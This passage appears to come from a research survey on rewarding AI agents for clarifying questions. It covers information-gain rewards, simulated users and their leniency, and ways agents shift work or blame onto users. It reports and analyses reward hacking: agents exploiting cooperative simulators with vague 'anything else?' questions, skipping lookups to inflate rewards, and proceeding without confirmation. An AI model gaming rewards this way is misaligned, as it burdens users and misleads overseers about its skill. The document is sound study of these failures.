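The table gives results on PACIFIC for models with 7 billion parameters. The answer score measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one, and selectivity is the gap between the two ask rates.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when unclear | Asks when clear | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that always asks first | 17.7 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 48.1 | 32.9% | 41.0% | −8.1 |
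| Imitation only | 58.1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| CIGAsk, full reward | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% | 61.3 |
| CIGAsk without information gain | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% | 59.6 |
| CIGAsk without the ask bonus | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% | 13.5 |
| CIGAsk without either | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 5.2 |

The bonus taught the model to ask, and the model learned to tell unclear queries from clear ones. But most queries in PACIFIC are clear, and the model asked about 26% of those. If the test set also has 16% unclear queries, the model asked about roughly 270 unclear queries and 430 clear ones. It chose correctly between asking and answering 76% of the time, while a model that never asked would have been right 84% of the time. The reason to prefer the trained model is that its answers are better, if the user doesn't mind the extra questions.

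The reward doesn't always lead to this many needless questions. When Li, Wu and Meng applied the same method to Gemma-2-9B, a model from another family, it asked clarifying questions on 81.3% of unclear queries and only 3.1% of clear ones.

They also retrained the method on AmbigNQ, where the bonus alone favours always asking. The share of exactly correct answers was 51%, up from 11% with imitation alone. They don't give separate ask rates for clear and unclear AmbigNQ queries, which would show whether the model learned to ask about everything. A CIGAsk model asked on only 5.6% and 9.4% of queries in two trivia sets it had never seen, but that test seems to have used the model trained on PACIFIC, where the bonus favours not asking.

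Rewarding information gain raised the answer score by 5 points and hardly changed selectivity, as expected from a reward that compares questions with each other. The effect was much larger with the 3-billion-parameter model. Without the gain reward, that model asked questions about as often, but its answers after asking scored close to zero.

Each of these figures comes from a single training run, so the 5 points are uncertain. Changing the bonus from 0.3 to 0.1 or 0.5 lowered the answer score to about 70, which is worse than removing the bonus. It's hard to see why a weaker bonus would lower the score more than having no bonus, so I suspect some of the difference is chance. The bonus's effect on selectivity is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it.

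The reward also depends on the simulated user replying sensibly. When the open model Qwen2.5-7B replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user, the answer score was 78.3 and selectivity was 63.6, almost the same as before. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, they fell to 67.7 and 33.2. Li, Wu and Meng checked eight replies from each open model. All eight from the 7B model matched what the user was supposed to mean, but only one from the 3B model did. In one case, the agent asked which expense the user meant, and the simulated user named research and development instead of selling and administrative costs. Such a reply can make the gain for a good question negative.

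### Change in the agent's next action

CIGAsk requires the correct answer. InfoPO avoids this by measuring how much the reply changes what the agent does next. After the agent acts on a reply, the same model calculates the probability of that action twice, once with the actual reply in the conversation and once with the reply replaced by "No information found." The reward is the difference between the two log-probabilities, averaged over the tokens of the action.

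If the reply "the 11th" raises the probability of booking the 11th from 50% to 99%, the gain is again 0.68 (treating the booking as one token). But the agent gets the same reward for its question if it misreads the reply and confidently books the wrong flight. In principle, an agent could also raise this reward by repeating the user's words in its next message, since those words would be improbable without the reply. The InfoPO paper doesn't report this behaviour.

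The measure works poorly as the only reward. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.326 across several benchmarks before training and 0.319 after training on this reward alone. When InfoPO combined it with a reward for the final result, the average rose to 0.481.

A gate controls the combination, weighting the change in the next action most heavily when all attempts at a task end equally well and less as the results spread out. On the customer-service tasks, the published settings reduce that weight almost to zero when only one of five attempts succeeds. This part of the reward mainly helps the model get started on tasks it can't yet do.

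The experimenters also tested whether the reward encouraged broad questions such as "Could you tell me more?" They took the tenth of turns with the highest gain and counted how many asked for a specific missing detail and how many were broad:

| | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Specific questions among the highest-gain turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Broad questions among the highest-gain turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
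| Average gain from a specific question | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Average gain from a broad question | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Turns per task | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the gate, broad questions became more common and earned higher rewards than specific ones, conversations grew longer, and average task results for Qwen3-4B fell from 0.481 to 0.425. I think this counts as observed gaming, though only in a version that the experimenters weakened to test it. The gate reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, as broad questions still made up an eighth of the highest-gain turns.

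### Belief in the user's goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for making the user's true goal more probable. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to watch a customer-service agent and decide after each tool call whether to ask the user something. The goal is a written description of everything the user wants, and the Information Gain Reward is:

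reward = average log-probability of the goal's tokens, given the question and reply − the same average without them

If the model asks nothing, the reward is zero. In one case, a customer wanted to exchange sneakers and pay with a particular gift card. Asking for the payment method raised the average from −3.26 to −2.62, for a reward of about 0.65. Asking the customer to confirm the new size and colour, which the customer had already given, lowered the average slightly, for a reward of −0.05. Questions already answered in the conversation therefore lose a little reward.

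In their first experiments, Deng and colleagues used a cooperative simulated user that revealed the next part of its goal whenever the model asked a broad question. The model soon learned to keep asking whether there was any additional information. This earned high rewards but failed on harder cases that needed precise questions. It is a clear observed case of user-simulator hacking, although the researchers give no rates. They kept the reward formula and fixed the problem by changing the simulated user's instructions, so that it answered broad questions with "No, that's all" and gave facts only in reply to specific ones.

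With the stricter user, training cut the number of questions per task from 4.2 to 1.3. The agent's success rate was 17.8%, compared with 14.9% before this training and 15.4% with no questions. On 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, these differences amount to only a few successes. Averaged over five agents, the gain over asking no questions was larger, at 3.7 points. Another version, trained on a language model's opinion of its questions, asked 2.9 per task and succeeded only 13.2% of the time.

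Deng and colleagues also report that success fell to 12.8% when they rewarded the probability after the reply without subtracting the probability before it. This is puzzling, because their training compares several possible questions at the same point in a conversation. The probability before the reply is the same for all of them, so subtracting it shouldn't affect the comparison. The difference may come from how each version scored the decision to ask nothing, or from chance.

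### Frozen and moving scorers

InfoPO and the Information Gain Reward both use the model being trained to calculate the reward. Li, Wu and Meng object that such a reward can drift, because the same question and reply may receive a different score after each update. Dou gives the same reason for using a frozen scorer.

Training could also exploit drift in the scorer. Suppose the scorer gives "the 11th" a probability of 50% before the reply and 99% after it, for a gain of 0.68. If training made the model worse at guessing, so that its first estimate fell to 20%, the same question would gain 1.60, more than double the original reward. Deng and colleagues prevent training from adjusting the scorer directly to increase the gain, but the scorer still changes because it shares its weights with the model that asks.

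Only one experiment compares the two designs directly. Li, Wu and Meng trained CIGAsk again with the current model as scorer and left everything else the same:

| Scorer | Answer score | Asks when unclear | Selectivity | Average reward, early and late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 79.5 | 87.3% | 61.3 | 0.62, 0.78 |
| Current model | 60.7 | 23.3% | 13.5 | 0.47, 0.53 |

The frozen scorer did far better, which is a good practical reason to use one, but the result doesn't establish that drift caused the difference. A model that exploited a moving scorer should earn a rising reward while its work got worse. The model trained with the moving scorer hardly increased its reward, and it seems never to have learned to ask. Each version was also run only once.

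The other two projects also used scorers that changed during training, and neither collapsed. Deng and colleagues tracked both halves of their reward. The probability of the goal before the reply rose and fell without a lasting decline, while the gain after the reply tended to grow, so the model doesn't seem to have become worse at predicting the goal beforehand. InfoPO's full version also kept improving, although its final-result reward would have helped keep training stable.

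Drift is a plausible explanation for one poor result, but nobody has measured it. A developer could do so by scoring the same set of conversations with each saved version of the model. If the gains changed between versions, the scorer would have drifted.

A frozen scorer has limits too, because it can't learn to use replies that the trained model has learned to use well. *IG-Search* found that gain was also misleading on questions the model could already answer, where it was small or even negative however good the search was.

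### What an agent could still exploit

Freezing the scorer doesn't stop an agent from asking the user for the answer. Suppose 100 flights to London look equally likely to be the right one, and asking about the date rules out half of them. The right flight's probability rises from 1% to 2%, and CIGAsk's formula gives the question a reward of 0.21. If the agent instead shifts its work to the user by asking them to compare the flights and send back the number of the best one, the probability rises to nearly 100% and the question gets the maximum reward of 0.60.

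CIGAsk guards against this by instructing its simulated user, GPT-4o, that it doesn't know the answer, must never give figures, and should reveal only the one detail the agent asked about. That works for PACIFIC, where the user knows which year they mean and the table holds the amount. Separating such details from the answer is harder in a task where the user could work out the result with some effort. None of the three projects reports an agent that learned to ask for the answer.

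Information gain can also reward a question about something the agent could have looked up. In the London case, an agent that hasn't opened the user's calendar gives "the 11th" a probability of 50%, and a question about the date earns 0.20. If it reads the calendar first and becomes 95% sure, the same question raises the probability only to 99% and earns 0.01. The agent therefore earns more for its question if it doesn't read the calendar first. Deng and colleagues' prompt instructs the model not to ask for data it could retrieve with tools, but their reward doesn't depend on whether it follows that instruction. A question about an order number that the agent hasn't looked up would earn a gain like any other question.

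One possible remedy is to change the comparison. *Dr. Free* (2026), which scores question-and-answer pairs for training search agents, compares the probability of an answer given all the evidence with its probability given various shortcuts, such as a single passage. In its examples, adding a missing shortcut to the comparison turned a positive gain negative. For questions to a user, a developer could include the calendar in the conversation when calculating the probability without the reply. The question about the date would then score about 0.01 whether or not the agent had opened the calendar. However, the developer would have to know in advance which files or tools held the answer, which is feasible in a constructed test task but much harder in ordinary use.

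## Building the simulated user who answers

Every reward in the last two sections depends on the user's replies, so it matters how developers build the simulated user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, each task has a written instruction that tells the simulated customer what to ask for and on what terms, such as a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent never sees this instruction. It gets the company's policies, along with tools for reading and changing a database, and has to learn the rest by talking to the customer. When the conversation ends, a program gives the agent a score of 1 if the database is in the right state and 0 if it isn't.

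*LOGIGEN* sets up its customers in much the same way. Each one gets a description of a goal and its constraints, without tool names, internal identifiers or anything else that would reveal how to do the task. The customer and the agent take turns until the customer sends a stop signal, strays too far from the description or reaches a limit of 50 turns.

The description determines what the customer knows, but the simulation also needs rules for how much the customer reveals and what the agent must do to learn it. Without these rules, the model playing the customer falls back on its training as an assistant, which taught it to be helpful and explicit. CIGAsk instructs its simulated user to reveal only the one detail the agent asked about. HiL-Bench is stricter. Its answerer matches each question to a fixed list of facts and rejects any question that doesn't match.

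### What a lenient user is worth to an agent

Suppose the London booking lacks three details (the date, the airport and the number of bags) and the agent loses 1 point for each question. Asking about the details one at a time takes 3 points. The agent could instead start with "Anything else I should know?" and ask the three specific questions only if that fails. If *v* is the probability that the user answers the vague question in full, the agent loses on average:

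1 + 3(1 − *v*)

This is less than 3 whenever *v* is above one third. With *k* missing details the threshold is 1/*k*, so the vague question becomes more favorable as the request leaves out more. The agent loses 2 fewer points per booking if a simulated user always answers the question in full, but one more point if a person just says "No". Asking the vague question also means the agent doesn't have to notice what is missing, which is the skill the score was supposed to measure. The model that Deng and colleagues trained with a cooperative user learned to ask vague questions like this.

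A person who has given the date twice gets annoyed at the third request and may leave, but a simulated user tends to answer as politely as before. Repeating a question therefore doesn't lower the agent's score unless the reward includes a deduction for repeats.

Volunteered hints have the opposite effect. If the user's first message already contains the date, the airport and the bags, the agent has no reason to ask anything, and it learns that acting on the first message is safe. The same helpful model can therefore teach an agent to ask too many empty questions on one set of tasks and too few useful ones on another.

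A simulated user's approval of faulty work directly raises the agent's reward only when the reward includes the user's judgment. An agent that books the 11th for a user who wanted the 18th earns no reward under a database check, but it gets full marks if the reward is the simulated user's satisfaction and the user replies "Perfect, thanks!"

### Simulated customers compared with people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how lenient simulated customers are. They had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, three to a task. Each person chatted with the same agent, GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

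The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that played the user, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It did worse with the four models specially trained to imitate users or sound human than it did with people, which the researchers attributed to the models' difficulty following the role instructions, not to realism.

One pair of conversations, about returning an air purifier, shows where the extra success came from. The human customer wrote "Daiki Johnson 80273" when the agent asked for a name and postcode, gave a user name only after the first attempt failed, and answered "I am not sure" when asked which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, supplied each fact in a full sentence, confirmed the order number and refund method in one message, and finished in three turns. Overall, 29% of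 people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

To summarize such differences, the researchers calculated a likeness score for each behaviour:

likeness = 100 × 2 × the smaller rate ÷ (simulated rate + human rate)

The User-Sim Index measures how closely simulated users resemble people by averaging six scores. Four cover groups of behaviours such as hedging, the fifth compares the agent's success rates on easier and harder tasks, and the sixth compares survey ratings. GPT-4o's simulated customers hedged ("maybe", "I think") in 14.6% of their messages, while people hedged in 7.3%, which gives a likeness score of 67 for hedging. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, compared with 92.7 for one group of people scored against another.

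More capable models did not reliably simulate customers better. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7. A model could also resemble people closely in one respect and less so in others. The agent's success with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer tracked its success with people as closely as results from two groups of people tracked each other, but that model's overall index was only 60.3.

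The clarification part of the index measures how often the customer hedges, sounds certain, objects ("you already asked") or asks what the agent means. Some models playing the customer, including GPT-4o, hedged too much. UserLM-8B, which was trained to write like a user, hedged in 3% of its messages and sounded certain in 10.6%, against 1% for people. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked the agent to explain itself in 0.8% of messages, while GPT-5 mini with the standard prompt never did. Simulated customers can therefore express more or less doubt than people do, but these figures don't measure whether the agents asked good questions.

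The survey asked people whether the agent had asked too few, too many or about the right number of clarifying questions, and whether answering took low, medium or high effort. Their answers were nearly the same whether or not the conversation passed the database check. A reward for completing the task therefore gives almost no information about whether users felt pestered. It also doesn't match their view of the result very well, because they considered 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check successful.

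Using a language model to fill in the survey doesn't solve this. When GPT-5.1 rated the conversations, it scored the agent 1.11 points higher than people did on how human it seemed, on a three-level scale, and 0.83 points higher on willingness to use it again, on a five-level scale. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did. Training on such ratings would reward an agent for a manner that people don't much like.

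The 14-point difference in success is an upper estimate of how much easier the simulators' manner made the work, because the human customers were acting and some of them probably misread or forgot parts of their instructions, although the researchers used a language model to screen out poor role-play. All the customers lived in the United States, and the tasks covered only airlines and shops.

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini a more realistic user by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and push back. The share of its messages containing courtesies fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people, and it put slightly less of its information into the first two messages. But it now hedged in 13% of messages, twice as often as people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The agent's success rates with the simulated user also moved further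 from its success rates with people. This shows that correcting one habit can disturb others, though a single attempt on 50 tasks doesn't rule out a prompt that works.

### A predictable user and a varied one

The human study measured agents that were already trained. The main evidence about what happens during training is *LOGIGEN*'s comparison of a predictable simulated user with a more varied one. Both users were DeepSeek-V3.2 with the same instructions, but they had different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0.1, the model nearly always picks the most likely word, so it answers similar messages in nearly the same way, while its replies vary more at 1.0.

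The experimenters tested saved versions of both agents, which were 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They used DeepSeek-V3.2 again as the simulated user, and also GPT-4.1, which neither agent had encountered. The performance of the agent from the 0.1 run dropped sharply on retail tasks after step 600 or 700, but only with GPT-4.1. The agent from the 1.0 run had earned less reward in training, but its performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually surpassed that of the 0.1 agent.

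This is good evidence of overfitting to one user, because a general breakdown in training would have lowered the score with both test users, and it fell only with the unfamiliar one. The two runs also differed in only one setting. But the paper reports only one run of each kind, and reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs. The clearest fall was also in just one of the test's domains, with one unfamiliar user.

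The evidence for what the agent learned is weaker. The paper suggests that the agent found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but it gives no conversation showing this. The agent might instead have stopped practising how to deal with unexpected answers because it no longer got any. Either would be user-simulator hacking, but the two would need different fixes. Comparing conversations from before and after step 700 would help to tell them apart.

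The finding also bears on *LOGIGEN*'s main result. Its best agent trained with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer at temperature 1.0, then succeeded on 79.5% of tasks in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, with the same model as the customer. Several rival results in the same table come from tests with GPT-4.1 instead. The higher temperature should have limited any overfitting, but the agent's score with GPT-4.1 would be a fairer comparison.

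An exploratory experiment by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, shows how easily an agent's advantage with the simulated user it trained with can appear and disappear. They trained one agent with a small simulated user and another with a larger one from the same family. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better than the other with the user it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points. After eight passes, this advantage was gone. All the differences were within the noise of the test, and they trained each agent only once.

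### Replies with sentences missing

If easy users are the problem, training with harder ones should help. Bao and colleagues tested this by splitting each of the user's replies after the first message into sentences and replacing some at random with the word "inaudible" in brackets, leaving the user's character and knowledge unchanged. For example, a customer might ask to return a water bottle, give the order number and request a refund to the original card, but the agent would receive everything except the order number. The simulated customer isn't told that anything is missing.

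The table gives success rates for an agent with 4 billion parameters on τ²-bench's retail tasks and on ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks.

| Agent trained with | τ²-bench, full replies | τ²-bench, 40% masked | ToolWOZ, full replies | ToolWOZ, 40% masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 69.0% |
| Full replies | 53.9% | 41.2% | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| 20% masked | 45.1% | 40.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
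| 40% masked | 47.1% | 39.2% | 85.9% | 74.8% |

Masking lowered every agent's success, and training with masked replies did not reliably restore it. The best result in the last column is 2.5 points above that of the agent trained on full replies, but three runs of the same set-up differed by up to 6.1 points. Mixing different amounts of masking, or increasing it gradually, made no consistent difference either. For a smaller agent on ToolWOZ, the two mixed schedules lowered success with full replies by 9 to 11 points.

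Bao and colleagues told the agent that the customer's reply might be incomplete and that it should ask the customer to repeat it. The agent then asked about five times as often after a masked reply. But success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained model and fell by 1.2 for the trained one, both within the noise. A score based on whether the agent asks would have improved greatly.

To see why, they copied 150 conversations at a point where masking seemed to have removed something important and continued each one in several ways. Restoring the lost sentences raised the reward by 11 points. Making the agent ask once, at that point, raised it by 4.5, while making it ask after every masked reply raised it by only 1.3. Telling the agent which booking details were missing raised it by 1.5. The researchers later found that many of these points were mislabeled. In the 105 conversations whose labels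 held up, asking once recovered 25% of the loss, compared with 41% across all 150.

The agents were also poor at identifying what information they lacked. When Bao and colleagues had them list the missing booking details, they named 62 to 65% of the details marked as missing and 53 to 58% of those they had already received, a difference of less than 12 points. A much larger model named 75% of the details marked as missing and 2% of those it had received. The same labelling errors affect these figures, but hardly enough to explain a gap of that size.

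The next idea was to add 0.1 to the reward when the agent did anything to recover missing information, such as asking for it. A stricter version gave a bonus only if the agent recovered a masked fact. After 40 training steps, neither version had changed success on 100 new tasks by more than 2 points. The bonus affected the comparison between attempts in only 6.6% of groups in the first version and 1.9% in the second, so the agent could learn little from it.

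The looser bonus could be gamed because it rewarded the agent for asking questions, and 36% of the bonuses went to routine questions that followed the customer's opening message and repaired nothing. Yet the agent didn't start earning the bonus more often. The share of attempts that earned it went from 37% to 25% and then to 30%. A reward that can be gamed is evidently not enough to produce gaming if the bonuses are small and nearly every attempt in a group gets the same one. Forty steps is also a short time for an agent to learn to game a reward.

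A better way of assigning credit did help. Standard GRPO gives every message in an attempt the same adjustment, whether the agent used it to ask for the missing day or to repeat a failed search. In STAGPO, Bao and colleagues' method, the agent writes a private note before each action, recording what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. A program uses the notes to find messages the agent wrote in the same situation during different attempts at the same task, then compares how those attempts turned out.

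In the worked example, an agent makes three attempts at a restaurant booking. In each, it has found suitable restaurants but doesn't know the day. In two attempts it asks for the day and later succeeds, and in the third it books without asking and fails. GRPO would give every message in the failed attempt an adjustment of −1. With the comparison, the premature booking gets about −2.1. The reward has no term for asking questions, so an agent benefits from an extra question only if it leads to more success, or quicker success, than the alternatives tried at the same point.

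On ToolWOZ with 40% masking, this raised success from 72.0% to 76.8% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 74.8% to 81.5% for the 4-billion-parameter model. InfoPO, which rewards changes in the agent's next action, reached 74.0% and 77.9%. Unlike the GRPO agents, the STAGPO agents had first been trained to imitate 33 of their own successful conversations. The imitation training doesn't explain the result, because the smaller GRPO agent did worse with it (62.5%). Writing the notes without comparing the messages didn't help either. The method also scored highest on τ²-bench with masked replies, but for the larger model it beat the best alternative by only 1 point. The results for the larger model come from single runs.

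Training with the difficult user added little to these gains. The larger STAGPO agent, when trained only with full replies, still succeeded on 80.8% of ToolWOZ tasks with 40% masking, almost the same as the agent trained with masking. The smaller model succeeded on 72.9% when trained only with full replies and 76.8% when trained with masking.

Agents picked up two habits from training with an obliging simulated user. When masking removed the customer's "yes" to a proposed change, the untrained model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After training with full replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. The reward checked only the final database and the customer could be counted on to agree, so waiting for the answer had probably stopped mattering. Agents trained with masking learned to draw out longer answers. Even when nothing was masked, their customers wrote 28.7 sentences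 per conversation, compared with 19.1 for agents trained on full replies, in no more turns. This is a sensible precaution when parts of replies may be missing, and it takes no effort from a simulated customer, but a real customer would have to write about 50% more.

These experiments may make the agent's job easier than it would be with real omissions, because masking leaves a visible mark where a sentence was removed. When people forget to mention something, there is no mark to show the agent that anything is missing.

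### Difficult and realistic users

Masking changes what the agent hears, whereas *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, by Shim, Song and colleagues, changes how the customer behaves. Its simulated customers ask for things the agent's tools can't do, wander off the subject, lose their temper or send half-finished sentences such as "Book train, 2." The researchers started with a cooperative simulated user that reliably supplies everything in its goal, then added the bad behaviour, so that every feasible task stayed feasible. GPT-4.1 mini coped fairly well as the agent, but most of the other models did worse than with cooperative customers. Small models trained on conversations with a cooperative customer also did worse when the customer turned difficult.

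An impatient simulated customer seems a natural way to discourage redundant questions, provided its complaints have consequences for the agent. In this design, the customer complains when the agent reports a failure or takes too long after receiving all the information. If the customer keeps answering anyway, an agent whose reward depends on the finished task loses no reward by annoying it. If the customer hung up instead, the agent might be unable to finish the task and lose the reward.

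Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to play users and then used it to train agents. The model learned from real conversations, including a collection in which people recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, so it writes a private thought before each message. Further training rewarded it for 13 habits the researchers had identified in this collection, including hiding some criteria, changing requirements along the way and not cooperating with clarifying questions. A simulated user that withholds a fact must still know it, and the reward also depends on whether the behaviour comes at a natural moment.

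The researchers say such a model is needed because a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded on 82 to 84% of τ-bench tasks when leading general-purpose models played the customer, but on 63.6% with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured the same 63.6% for GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from their study, some of the 20-point gap is due to the newer agent rather than to easier customers.

The main experiment compared agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user, agents trained with MIMESIS, and agents trained with MIMESIS plus coaching. In the coached version, another model reads the simulated user's private thoughts after the conversation and writes notes on what the agent could have done better. Training then reinforces the parts of the agent's message that the notes make more probable. The agent never sees the thoughts or the notes when it is working. Phan and colleagues tested all three on eight interactive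 environments, three of them absent from training, with nine language models that had not played the user before:

| Training user | Average score | Lowest and highest with a single test user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 24.51, 27.59 |
| MIMESIS | 29.54 | 27.21, 31.10 |
| MIMESIS with coaching | 31.09 | 29.72, 32.53 |

Agents trained with MIMESIS scored higher than those trained with GPT-5.5 on all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and coaching raised the score each time. This consistency is evidence that the agents hadn't merely learned MIMESIS's quirks. It is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments would give, because the same trained agents met all nine users, and a lucky training run would raise all nine scores together. The comparison also doesn't show why MIMESIS worked better, since it differs from GPT-5.5 in its private thoughts, habits and training data as well as in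 how easily it gives information away. No people took part in the test, so it shows only that the skill carries over to other language models, most of which share the leniency that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Developers need a way to tell whether a simulated user is realistic. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested the available measures by planting faults in simulated users. They took real sessions in which people had worked with agents on websites, documents and games, and profiled each person's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. A model then played that person in a new session. The researchers changed the model's instructions to introduce one of ten faults and checked whether the faulty version scored lower on the measures.

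Two of the faults are the kinds of leniency described above: approving work that has errors or lacks required parts, and giving all the requirements in the opening messages. Other faults include stopping too early, favouring one agent, pursuing the wrong goal and helping the agent debug its work.

The researchers counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in a set fell reliably. They also tested whether scores could separate groups of sound sessions from groups containing faulty ones. In the table, 1.00 means a set's best measure always ranks the sound group higher, 0.50 is no better than chance, and 0 means it always ranks the faulty group higher. The table includes only the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index.

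| Set of measures | Faults detected, of 10 | Approves broken work: half faulty, all faulty | Gives everything at the start: half faulty, all faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena | 6 | 0.66, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.90 |
| VISTA | 5 | 0.16, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.92 |
| SWE-Together | 6 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.65, 0.80 |
| User-Sim Index | 0 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.56, 0.61 |
| The researchers' own | 10 | 0.45, 1.00 | 0.78, 0.96 |

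When the work was broken, VISTA's best measure almost always gave better scores to the simulated users who approved anything, so a developer who picked training users by that score would be selecting for the fault. The new set does very well when every session is faulty, but when half of them are, its group measures do no better than chance. Its single-session measures did detect the fault, giving the sound version the better score in 63% of matched pairs (counting ties as half), so it would be wise to use both kinds.

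The ten out of ten is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers designed their measures with these kinds of failure in mind. The zero for the User-Sim Index should also be discounted somewhat, because the index counts words and phrases typical of customer service and these sessions were about building things. The zero is therefore weak evidence against the comparison with people on τ-bench, where the index suited the tasks.

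The new set's group measures failed to penalize simulated users who stopped too early. Ordinary simulated users kept talking for more turns than people do, so ending their sessions early made them look more human. Because two errors can cancel in an average, a simulator can score as more human while it gets worse at inspecting the agent's work.

The new measure most useful for clarification may be the one that tracks where information comes from. A language model lists the key facts in a session and attributes each to the user or the agent. The score compares the ratio of user-supplied to agent-supplied facts with the same ratio in real sessions. If real users supply 40% of the facts and simulated ones supply 60%, the ratios are 0.67 and 1.5, and the score is 0.67 ÷ 1.5, or 44 out of 100. When simulated users supply too many of the facts, a low score is a sign that they are volunteering hints.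 Zhou, Hsu and colleagues scored six simulators on 351 sessions, and none came first on all three levels measured: ranking agents correctly, behaving like users in general, and staying faithful to the particular user.

### Varied users, realistic users and answer keys

Varying the simulated user's behavior is the easiest remedy, and the temperature experiment supports it, though with only one pair of runs. But temperature mostly changes wording. If the simulated user still gives the full answer to "Anything else?", the agent will learn to ask that question however the answer is phrased. Using several different models, as *LOGIGEN* recommends for future work, would help only if they don't all reveal too much in the same way, and the results from τ-bench suggest that most of them do.

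Varying the simulated users may also cause problems if they differ on when an agent deserves credit for returning to the user. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* speculates about agents trained on environments from many suppliers, each with its own standard for this, so that no general rule fits them all. An agent might learn to recognise each supplier's environments and behave accordingly, or just carry on with the task whatever happens. Similarly, if the only impossible tasks in training are short, it might learn to admit that it is stuck early on but never after hours of work. Neither idea has direct evidence, but both are a reason to vary how users talk while keeping the standard for a good handover the same.

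Realistic simulated users address leniency directly, and *MIMESIS* is the best evidence that agents benefit from them. But they are expensive to build and, as the planted faults show, hard to check. Real people also accept faulty work. Participants in *Is That Clear?* approved recommendations that broke a requirement they could see. Even a perfectly realistic simulated user would reward an agent for errors that people overlook, so the reward for the finished task should come from a check that doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

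A fixed answer key like HiL-Bench's keeps the simulated user from answering vague questions or volunteering hints, and it applies the same standard to every agent. But it makes the user less realistic and, like any answer key, rejects sensible questions that its writers didn't foresee.

These remedies fit together fairly well, though none of these experiments has combined them. A key can determine which fact a question should reveal, and a varied or realistic model can put that fact into words, as hesitantly or rudely as the designer likes. The designer would still need a separate rule for the user's patience, because neither the key nor the user's rudeness sets a penalty for repeated questions. The user could leave after the third repeat, or the agent could lose points for each one.

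## Keeping work and blame from moving to the user

A language model that plays the customer could often do the agent's job too. It may do so if the agent asks, and a check of the finished task won't show who did the work. Real users also go along with such requests, sometimes because they have stopped reading what the agent sends them.

### Four forms of responsibility shifting

Responsibility shifting takes at least four forms, and a score that discourages one can reward another.

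| What the agent does | In the London booking | Scores that credit it | Scores that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for something it could find | Asks for the date without opening the calendar | A record of whether it asked; information gain | A precision measure that counts such questions as misses, as iPrefBench's does |
| Asks for something the user can't know | Asks which fare code the airline's system will accept | A record of whether it asked; a judge who marks only style | CLARITI's answerability reward |
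| Seeks blanket approval | Puts a guessed date among a dozen details and asks "All OK?" | A count of approval requests; the user's satisfaction | A check of the booking that also counts approved errors |
| Hands back a feasible task | Suggests that the user phone the airline | A flat reward for deferring | A score for completed tasks |

An agent that asks users for something they can't know wastes their time and may also shift blame to them. A user who has never heard of fare codes might guess one, and the agent can then blame that guess if the booking fails.

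Ask-F1 gives no credit for the first three, because none of them matches a planted blocker. It doesn't penalize the fourth.

Of the ways an agent can shift work to the user, handing the task back is the hardest to score, because it is sometimes the right thing to do. Shim and colleagues left scenarios that end with a transfer to a human out of their evaluation. This simplifies scoring, but it makes every handover a failure, so training on such a test would teach an agent never to hand anything back. A flat reward for deferring teaches an agent to hand everything back. A test needs both tasks that the agent can finish and tasks that it can't, for the same reason that a test of clarifying questions needs control tasks.

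### When deference has value

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The gain from waiting is:

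gain from deferring = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

E stands for the robot's expected value, and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. If the human allows exactly the actions that help, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacked.

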